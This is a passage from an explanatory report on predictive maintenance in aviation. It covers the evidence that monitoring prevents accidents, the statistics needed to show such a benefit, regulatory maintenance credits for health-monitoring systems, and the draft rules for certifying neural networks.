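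Manufacturers are still adding algorithms after accidents. Aviation Week's *New H160 Maintenance, HUMS Algorithms After Brazil Ditching* reports that Airbus introduced new maintenance procedures and new health and usage monitoring system (HUMS) algorithms for its H160 helicopter after a ditching off Brazil in January 2026. Investigators had traced the accident to improper work on the rotor. An algorithm that recognised such mistakes on the first flight after maintenance could be valuable, because forecasts based on wear give no reason to expect trouble from a part that has just been serviced.

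### Accidents that US forces say they avoided

The US Army credits predictive maintenance with preventing four serious aircraft accidents. The Army defines a serious accident as one that destroys an aircraft, causes at least $2 million in damage, or kills or permanently disables someone. GAO repeats the Army's number but describes only one incident in detail, and does not make clear whether that incident is one of the four. In that incident, sensors on an AH-64 Apache helicopter detected a fault in a nose gearbox that might have failed within hours. The general in charge of Army aviation support said the warning may have saved the aircraft and its crew of two.

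This is close to the best kind of evidence available for a single case, because it includes the part, the fault and an estimate of the time left. A workshop report on the gearbox would make it stronger. The consequences of a failure are also uncertain, because an Apache has a nose gearbox for each of its two engines and losing one would not necessarily bring the helicopter down.

A simple formula helps in judging such claims. If monitoring leads to the removal of several damaged parts, the expected number of accidents prevented is

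$$A=\sum_i q_i\,(1-d_i),$$

where $q_i$ is the chance that part $i$ would have caused an accident if it had failed in flight, and $d_i$ is the chance that a crew or mechanic would have found the damage first. To count four damaged parts as four accidents is to assume that each would certainly have caused one. If the chance of an accident was 50% and other checks would have caught half of the faults, the four removals prevented one accident on average.

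The Navy and Marine Corps estimate that monitoring prevented 29 emergency landings by H-1 helicopters. Mechanics replaced faulty parts, including contaminated or cracked bearings, before they failed. The damage found in these parts makes the estimate more convincing than a count of alerts would be. But most emergency landings end safely, so preventing 29 of them may have prevented very few accidents.

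The Navy's other claim is about pilots who became unwell in flight because of low oxygen or changes in cabin pressure. Such episodes in F/A-18 fighters and related jets rose from 13 in fiscal year 2010 to 165 in 2017. In 2019, the Navy introduced a predictive tool for these aircraft and reports that episodes then fell by about 80%. A drop that large is unlikely to be due to chance alone, and many of the episodes could have ended in a crash.

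But in the same period, the Navy also changed its cabin-pressure and oxygen equipment and the way it maintained that equipment. Those changes may have caused some of the fall. The count also depends on pilots recognising and reporting their symptoms, which they probably do more often when the problem is in the news. GAO gives no comparison that would separate these effects.

None of these examples is clear evidence for neural networks. The accounts mention sensors, historical data and adjusted maintenance intervals, but not the type of model that produced the warnings.

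### Engines far from an airport

Airlines have long monitored engines for safety. A twin-engined aircraft that loses an engine over an ocean must reach an airport on its remaining engine. Under extended operations (ETOPS) rules, an airline needs special approval to fly such an aircraft more than an hour from a suitable airport. US regulations require airlines with this approval to monitor engine condition so that they can correct deterioration before it affects safety. They typically track trends in temperatures, shaft speeds, vibration and oil use, which an engineer can do without a neural network.

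The same regulations use the rate of in-flight shutdowns as a check on the whole programme. If the 12-month average exceeds a set limit, the airline must look for common causes. The limit is 0.05 shutdowns per 1,000 engine hours for routes up to two hours from an airport, and 0.02 for most routes more than three hours away.

A rough calculation shows why shutdowns matter. At a rate of 0.02 shutdowns per 1,000 hours, an engine shuts down once in 50,000 hours on average. On an eight-hour flight with two engines, the chance that one shuts down is 16 in 50,000, or about 1 in 3,100. The chance that the other then shuts down during a three-hour diversion is 3 in 50,000. If the shutdowns are independent, both happen on about one flight in 52 million. Halving the shutdown rate would reduce this to about one in 208 million, a quarter of the original risk. The benefit would be smaller if a shared cause,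 such as contaminated fuel, could stop both engines.

Jet engines now shut down far less often than they did when the US introduced these rules in 1985. Monitoring has very probably helped, because it lets airlines remove an engine that is running hot or losing oil before it fails. But engine makers also improved their designs, and airlines adopted other precautions, such as not having the same mechanic work on both engines. The rules require monitoring on every aircraft in this kind of service, so there is no unmonitored group for comparison. The record supports using design, maintenance and monitoring together, but it cannot show how much a neural network would add.

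### How long would accident rates take to give an answer?

Suppose that component failures a model could predict cause one accident per 10 million flights, and that the model halves this rate. Analysts could look for the difference by comparing two groups of aircraft that make the same number of flights, one with the model and one without. On average, two-thirds of these accidents would happen in the group without the model, compared with half if the model had no effect.

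The number of accidents needed to tell these two cases apart is roughly

$$n=\frac{\left(1.96\sqrt{\tfrac12\cdot\tfrac12}+0.84\sqrt{\tfrac13\cdot\tfrac23}\right)^2}{\left(\tfrac12-\tfrac13\right)^2}\approx 68.$$

The 1.96 limits the chance of a false positive to 5%, and the 0.84 gives the comparison 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting a real improvement. Of the 68 accidents, about 46 would be in the comparison group and about 23 in the group with the model. At one accident per 10 million flights, the comparison group would need 460 million flights to have 46 accidents, and the group with the model would need the same number of flights.

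The world's airlines make roughly 40 million flights a year. Even if half of those flights used the model and half did not, the comparison would take 23 years. By then, airlines would have replaced many of the aircraft and changed the model several times. Detecting a benefit would take much longer if the model prevented a fifth of these accidents instead of half, because each group would then need about 3.5 billion flights.

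Helicopters have higher accident rates but much smaller fleets. If gearbox failures caused one accident per million flight hours, each group would need to fly 46 million hours. At 1,000 hours per helicopter a year, a fleet of 100 would take 460 years to do so.

By the same arithmetic, if a model doubled the accident rate because airlines relaxed their inspections, accidents would accumulate faster, but the comparison would still take about 11 years and 68 accidents to detect the increase. An airline therefore cannot rely on accident statistics to learn in time that its model is dangerous.

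### Counting damage instead of accidents

The practical alternative is to count precursors, such as in-flight engine shutdowns, which can come before an accident but are much more common. At one shutdown per 50,000 engine hours, the comparison group would need 2.3 million engine hours to record the 46 events. A group of 200 twin-engined airliners, each flying 4,000 hours a year, would reach that in about 17 months.

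A precursor is useful only if preventing it also prevents accidents. Engine shutdowns could fall with little effect on accidents if the model caught gradual oil leaks, which usually end in a safe diversion, but missed cracked discs, which can throw metal through the cabin. Analysts would need to count each type of failure separately and give the most weight to the dangerous ones.

They also have to count both the faults that monitoring catches and those it misses. Suppose ten gears crack in a fleet each year, and better monitoring raises the number found in time from three to eight. Reports of cracked gears will more than double while failures in flight fall from seven to two. Someone who looked only at the reports might conclude that the gears were getting worse.

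One of the best-documented cases of early detection involved the same type of gear that failed on G-REDL. In March 2011, mechanics found small particles on a magnetic chip detector of another Super Puma, G-REDN. After 25 hours of closer checks with no new particles, they returned it to normal monitoring. At a routine inspection in April, 87 flying hours after the first find, they discovered three more particles and removed the gearbox. Jarvis and Sleight report that the workshop found five damaged areas on the bearing track of a second-stage planet gear. The damage was real and the part was critical, but mechanics detected the problem by inspecting a magnetic chip detector, and neither HUMS nor the cockpit had shown any sign of the last particles.

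People can learn from such evidence only if workshops preserve it. The manufacturer knew of nine cases of flaking on these planet gears between 2001 and 2009, but its records were incomplete, and investigators heard that overhaul shops had thrown rejected gears away. The company did not routinely send rejected gears for laboratory examination because it had decided that this kind of damage did not threaten the helicopter. The Norwegian investigators later found that only a few of the gears had ever reached their intended life. This high rate of early removals was itself a warning sign that could be seen without a neural network.

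### What is a silent monitor worth?

The absence of an alert should reassure an engineer only as far as the system can detect the fault. Suppose a mechanic finds a metal particle and judges the chance of serious damage to be 20%. If the vibration monitor detects 60% of such damage and shows nothing, the chance falls to about 9%, but it stays at 20% if the monitor cannot detect that type of damage at all. A review after the G-REDL accident found no change in vibration in any known case of this kind of planet gear bearing flaking on that helicopter type, so a normal reading was almost no evidence that a bearing was free of it.

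An empty screen can also mean that the data never arrived, as happened with G-REDL's 667 chip warnings. A safer display would distinguish between "no fault found", "no data received" and "this system cannot detect that fault". A model that gives a whole gearbox a single health score could make the problem worse, because a good score might seem to cover parts the sensors cannot monitor.

Confidence in one check can lead people to abandon another. In 1986, the Super Puma's manufacturer told operators that it no longer supported laboratory analysis of gearbox oil, which can reveal metal particles too small for a chip detector. It said that waiting for the conventional warnings had never put an aircraft at risk. But in 1980, a similar gearbox failure had killed 12 people in a Puma in Brunei, and later analysis of its oil samples showed that a timely warning had been possible. The AAIB concluded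 that oil analysis might also have helped to identify the damage on G-REDL.

Postponing an inspection carries the same risk. Suppose a hypothetical part has visible damage for 250 flight hours before it fails, and each inspection has an independent 70% chance of finding it. If mechanics inspect the part every 100 hours, they get two or three chances to find the damage and miss it about 6% of the time. If the airline relies on a model and inspects every 200 hours, they get one or two chances and miss it about 25% of the time. To restore the original level of safety, the model has to catch 76% of the damage that mechanics miss on the longer schedule.

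It is difficult to prove that neural-network predictive maintenance can prevent accidents involving the most critical parts, because there are few recorded cases of damage to test it on. Even if a model caught every case in a test, the test would need 11 cases to show with 95% confidence that the model's recall was at least 76%. The Super Puma's manufacturer had recorded only nine cases of planet gear damage in nine years.

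## What do regulators let a prediction change?

An airline can add work to its maintenance programme much more easily than it can remove work. If mechanics replace a valve early because of an alert but still carry out every required inspection, the alert is advisory. A maintenance credit is a regulator's approval to replace, change or postpone a required task based on monitoring data. Most of the airline systems described so far appear to be advisory.

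In the US, the FAA's Advisory Circular 43-218, *Operational Authorization of Integrated Aircraft Health Management Systems* (2022, last updated in December 2025 with editorial changes only), explains when an airline needs authorisation to use monitoring data. An airline needs it before relying on the data alone to decide that a system is safe to fly, or using the data to change a required task. It doesn't need authorisation for extra tasks of its own that don't affect airworthiness. In the FAA's example, a manufacturer sets a brake alert at 2% of wear remaining. The airline may remove the brake at 5% to avoid a costlier repair, but it may relax alert levels in its approved programme only if the monitoring system is certified for credit.

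### One oil check by two routes

Rajamani's *Guidance for the Certification and Continued Airworthiness of IVHM Functions for Aviation* describes an engine in which mechanics check the oil system's magnetic chip detectors every 100 engine flight hours. The manufacturer then adds a monitor that estimates the debris in the flowing oil and issues an alert if the amount exceeds a set threshold. If the monitor is advisory, the 100-hour checks continue. If it receives a credit, the interval grows to 500 hours, and mechanics depend on the monitor between checks.

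Suppose a damaged bearing sheds visible metal for 150 hours before it fails, each check has an independent 80% chance of finding the damage, and the monitor catches half of the damage that the checks miss. These figures are all invented.

| | Checks every 100 hours | Checks every 500 hours |
|---|---|---|
| Damage missed by the checks alone | 12% | 76% |
| Damage missed by the checks and the monitor | 6% | 38% |

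The same monitor halves the missed damage when it is advisory, but more than triples it when it replaces checks. To replace checks without increasing the missed damage, it would have to catch 84% of the damage that the 500-hour checks miss, by the same reasoning as for the postponed inspection earlier. Showing that would take at least 18 cases of real damage with no misses. An advisory monitor doesn't need such proof as long as mechanics do the checks as carefully as before, because the checks stay in place even if the monitor is useless.

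### Credit within MSG-3

In 2018, the International Maintenance Review Board Policy Board, a group of national aviation authorities, added a step called Level 3 to MSG-3 through Issue Paper 180. In this step, analysts who have classified a failure and chosen a task ask whether monitoring could do the same job. Monitoring can replace the task or be combined with it, such as an oil monitor with a 500-hour check.

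The board has amended the step twice. Issue Paper 197 (2021) clarified which features certification staff must approve, and Issue Paper 211 (2023) covered how to determine whether monitoring is effective. According to EASA's *Meeting Notes 2025 IMRBPB Annual Meeting* (2025), the board planned a new edition of MSG-3, revision 2025.1, to include every paper approved since 2023.

Earlier minutes of the board, published by EASA, exclude failures in categories 5 and 8, the evident and hidden safety categories, from Level 3. Under Level 3, therefore, monitoring could not replace a task that exists to prevent a dangerous failure.

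In *Regulatory pathways to certifiable condition based maintenance solutions in aviation*, Meissner, Pohya and colleagues (2025) find that Issue Papers 180 and 197 require monitoring to be effective and to give enough lead time, but do not specify how a manufacturer should demonstrate effectiveness. The issue papers also leave out the qualification of hardware and software, both on the aircraft and on the ground.

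Engineering standards only partly fill this gap. SAE International's *A Process for Utilizing Aerospace Propulsion Health Management Systems for Airworthiness Credit* sets out a process for engines but leaves open "how much mitigation and evidence are enough?" The applicant and the regulator have to settle that. In May 2025, SAE followed it with ARP7122, a standard that covers the whole aircraft and gives designers a checklist of nine questions. As Rajamani explains, ARP7122 also allows for monitoring built into a new aircraft from the start, when there is no older maintenance task to replace or fall back on.

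### What the airline has to arrange

Even after a manufacturer has certified a system for credit, each US airline needs its own authorisation, known as operations specification D302. It must tell its FAA office at least 90 days before it intends to use the credit. The FAA also expects it to plan for the following:

- **Missing data.** Mechanics may have to go back to the manual task if readings do not arrive.
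- **Qualified people.** Anyone who uses the data to declare a system airworthy needs a mechanic's or repairman's certificate.
- **Mixed fleets.** The airline has to keep track of parts that move between aircraft with and without certified monitoring.
- **Ground computers.** Their accuracy and integrity should match those of the rest of the system.

Monitoring cannot replace a required inspection item, which is work that a separate, authorised inspector has to check. If monitoring meets an airworthiness limitation or another regulatory requirement, the FAA treats the monitored system as critical by default.

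The FAA also asks for some of the evidence that published accounts of predictive maintenance usually lack. It says operators that do not need a formal surveillance programme should report every confirmed fault that a certified system missed, and every fault it detected that workshop tests did not confirm. An analyst could use those two counts and the number of correct alerts to estimate precision and recall, but the circular does not set a minimum for either. Meissner and colleagues object that the FAA refers airlines to the manufacturer for the technical standards without telling the manufacturer what it has to prove.

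### Helicopters have guidance but few credits

The FAA's guidance on HUMS credits, known as MG 15, is older and belongs to the advisory circulars on helicopter certification. Rajamani cites a 2003 version, and Meissner and colleagues still used it as the reference in 2025. An applicant has to describe the intended use, understand the physics of the failure, validate the method and introduce it into service under controlled conditions. The approval covers the whole chain, from the sensor to the decision on the ground. Because that chain often includes ordinary office computers, the FAA suggests safeguards such as parallel data paths and independently written software.

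However, according to Meissner and colleagues, the guidance excludes monitoring for functions whose failure could be catastrophic. That would rule out the planet gears that failed on the two Super Pumas, where better monitoring would be most valuable. The Policy Board minutes that set out the limits of Level 3 also record that no HUMS had yet been certified for credit under Issue Paper 170, the board's helicopter paper. Helicopter makers also saw little use for Issue Paper 180, because most of the parts they monitor fall into the two excluded safety categories.

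### Boeing's first tasks on the 787

Boeing's Condition Based Scheduled Maintenance is the clearest example of an approved credit on an airliner. Boeing lists tyre pressure, brake wear and fuel filter checks as the first tasks approved for the 787. The airline uses alerts that regulators have accepted in the 787's maintenance review board report, instead of sending a mechanic to each aircraft at a fixed interval. The software also checks that the aircraft is still sending usable data.

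These tasks are good candidates because engineers can test the monitoring without waiting for failures. A mechanic can check the sensor reading against a gauge on any tyre, healthy or not. Fifty 787s, with ten wheels each, would provide 500 comparisons from a single round of checks. Forecasting is also simple enough to do without a neural network. If a tyre is 12 psi above its minimum pressure and loses 1 psi a day, it will reach the minimum in about 12 days.

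Boeing says on its product page that its service is the only predictive maintenance solution approved for scheduled maintenance based on actual condition, and that the capability is limited to "select fleets". Whether it is the only one depends on how Boeing defines such a solution, because Meissner and colleagues list earlier approvals for sensors that monitor aircraft structure, including the rear pressure bulkhead of the Boeing 737 and Wi-Fi antenna installations.

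The 787 system has been approved, but at the Policy Board's meeting in May 2025, Boeing's representative said it was too early to assess its effectiveness. Airbus was still in a trial phase and expected its first applications by the end of that year, probably focused on its next generation of aircraft.

### Does any credit rest on a neural network?

No approved maintenance credit is publicly known to use a neural network. Boeing does not name the method behind its three 787 tasks. It mentions AI for recommended repairs and for alerts on other systems, such as air conditioning and flight controls, but not for these tasks. The technical details of the structural approvals are undisclosed, so a neural network could be involved, but there is no evidence of one.

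The FAA has agreed on how a company could certify a neural network for a purpose other than maintenance. In *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer describe a small network from Collins Aerospace that recommends a cruising altitude. Collins gave the FAA a description of the network, its operating conditions, its training data and its test results. It chose this function for its low safety risk, since the pilot can ignore a poor recommendation. A network that cancels an inspection would be harder to approve, because the part might go hundreds of hours before anyone looks at it again.

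Bezzecchi and colleagues expected EASA to grant its first approvals of machine-learning systems by the end of 2025. EASA (2026) mentions no such approvals in its September 2026 account of its work on AI.

### What machine-learning assurance asks for

Engineers build conventional aviation software from written requirements, trace each requirement to the code that fulfils it, and check that their tests exercise every part of the code. Neither method works well on a neural network. No single weight corresponds to a requirement, and almost every input passes through the whole network, so one test can exercise all of it and still reveal very little.

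Regulators therefore want evidence about the data and the training as well as the finished model. Suppose that engineers replaced the oil monitor's simple threshold with a neural network:

| Requirement | What it would mean for the oil monitor |
|---|---|
| Defined operating domain | State the engine types, oil temperatures and shaft speeds the network covers, and what happens outside them |
| Data quality | Use accurate workshop findings that represent the whole fleet, including bearings that never triggered an alert |
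| Generalisation and robustness | Test it on engines kept out of training, and check that small sensor errors do not change the answer |
| Explainability | Show mechanics which readings caused the alert, and give engineers enough detail to investigate mistakes |
| Monitoring after release | Compare its answers with the remaining chip-detector checks and look for changes in the data |
| Control of retraining | Record the data and settings behind each version, and test a new version before it enters service |

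Generalisation is the hardest of these to prove when failures are rare. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that EASA asks for measurable limits on how much worse a model could perform on new data. One standard limit, for a model that engineers fixed before testing it on $n$ independent failures, is

$$\text{true miss rate}\le\text{test miss rate}+\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{2n}},$$

which holds with a probability of at least $1-\delta$. If the network misses two failures out of 50, its test miss rate is 4%, but at 95% confidence the true rate could be as high as 21%. With 40 misses in 1,000 failures, the limit drops to 8%. Either limit applies only if future failures resemble those in the test. EASA's *Artificial Intelligence* describes a two-year research project on this problem, which the European Union's Horizon Europe programme funded and EASA managed. It examined guarantees of generalisation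 and how well data represent real operations.

Restricting retraining makes it harder to keep a model accurate as the fleet changes. The FAA distinguishes "learned" models, which stay fixed once in service, from "learning" models, which continue to adapt, and its first approvals will cover only learned models. A fixed model is easier to check. An airline could still retrain it offline every year, but would need new test evidence each time.

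How much work an airline does to qualify a prediction tool should depend on how it uses the tool's output. EASA suggests that a tool may not need qualification if someone independently verifies everything it produces. If an organisation relies on unverified output for safety, the tool should meet a standard that matches the risk. A mechanic who tests a valve after an alert verifies that alert. But if the airline skips a check because the network gave no alert, nobody verifies that the network was right.

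### Rules still in draft

EASA is writing general guidance before it approves many applications. Under Issue 2 of its concept paper on AI, published in March 2024, EASA initially accepts only models trained offline on labelled examples. It excludes software at the two most demanding assurance levels, A and B, which apply where an error could have catastrophic or hazardous effects. In June 2026, EASA opened a ten-week consultation on a proposed third issue. This would cover more highly automated systems and add techniques such as reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error.

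Binding European rules are further away. In November 2025, EASA published a proposal on AI trustworthiness, NPA 2025-07, in response to the European Union's AI Act. Bailey (2025) reports in *EASA opens first artificial intelligence consultation* that a follow-up proposal, planned for 2026, would apply this general framework to the rules for each area of aviation. EASA's September 2026 paper still describes NPA 2025-07 as a proposal and does not mention the follow-up.

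The FAA prefers to learn from individual applications. Its 2024 roadmap for AI safety sets out principles instead of detailed rules and recommends starting with low-risk functions. The agency wants applicants to measure the finished model's expected error, its sensitivity to small changes in the input, and how completely the data cover its operating domain.

Both agencies are involved in a standard from SAE International and the European standards body EUROCAE, known as ARP6983 in the US and ED-324 in Europe. In August 2025, SAE International & EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025) gave June 2026 as the target for publication, but EUROCAE's *WG-114*, a status page for the working group, later listed the standard as a draft due on 31 December 2026, with supporting documents to follow in mid-2027. The first edition will cover only assurance levels C and D, where errors have less serious effects,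 so a network meant to replace an inspection of a critical gearbox would probably fall outside it.

### Should credit come faster?

Supporters of faster credit point out that most scheduled checks find nothing. Meissner and colleagues argue that these checks take up scarce labour and keep aircraft on the ground. The International Air Transport Association, quoted in *Regulatory Aspects for Health Management in Aviation*, complained in 2023 that regulators, operators and manufacturers still did not recognise certified credit. The 787 approvals suggest this has begun to change. Rajamani thinks recent guidance makes it harder to argue that regulators oppose health monitoring.

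Moving faster could also improve safety, because inspectors miss damage and an oil monitor can catch debris that appears between two checks. Regulators could reasonably expect monitoring to be at least as good as the inspection it replaces, rather than perfect. SAE's guidelines include such a comparison, but Meissner and colleagues note that the guidelines do not explain how to determine the monitoring system's performance.

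But a check that finds no fault can still be useful, because it may confirm that a backup works. A network that cannot detect a certain kind of fault also has that weakness on every aircraft that uses it, whereas an inspector who overlooks a crack usually affects only one. In Business Aviation Insider's *Predictive AI Systems Could Revolutionize Aviation Maintenance* (2024), the maintenance consultant Len Beauchemin says that mechanics still perform too many tasks only out of habit, but he wants AI to complement scheduled maintenance and never to lower the present standard of airworthiness.

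The case for caution is stronger for neural networks that forecast rare, dangerous failures than for sensors that measure something a mechanic can easily check. For tasks in between, an airline could extend the interval in steps and keep the original checks on a random tenth of its engines. In the oil example, it would avoid 72% of the checks instead of 80%, and the remaining 100-hour checks would help reveal damage the monitor had missed.
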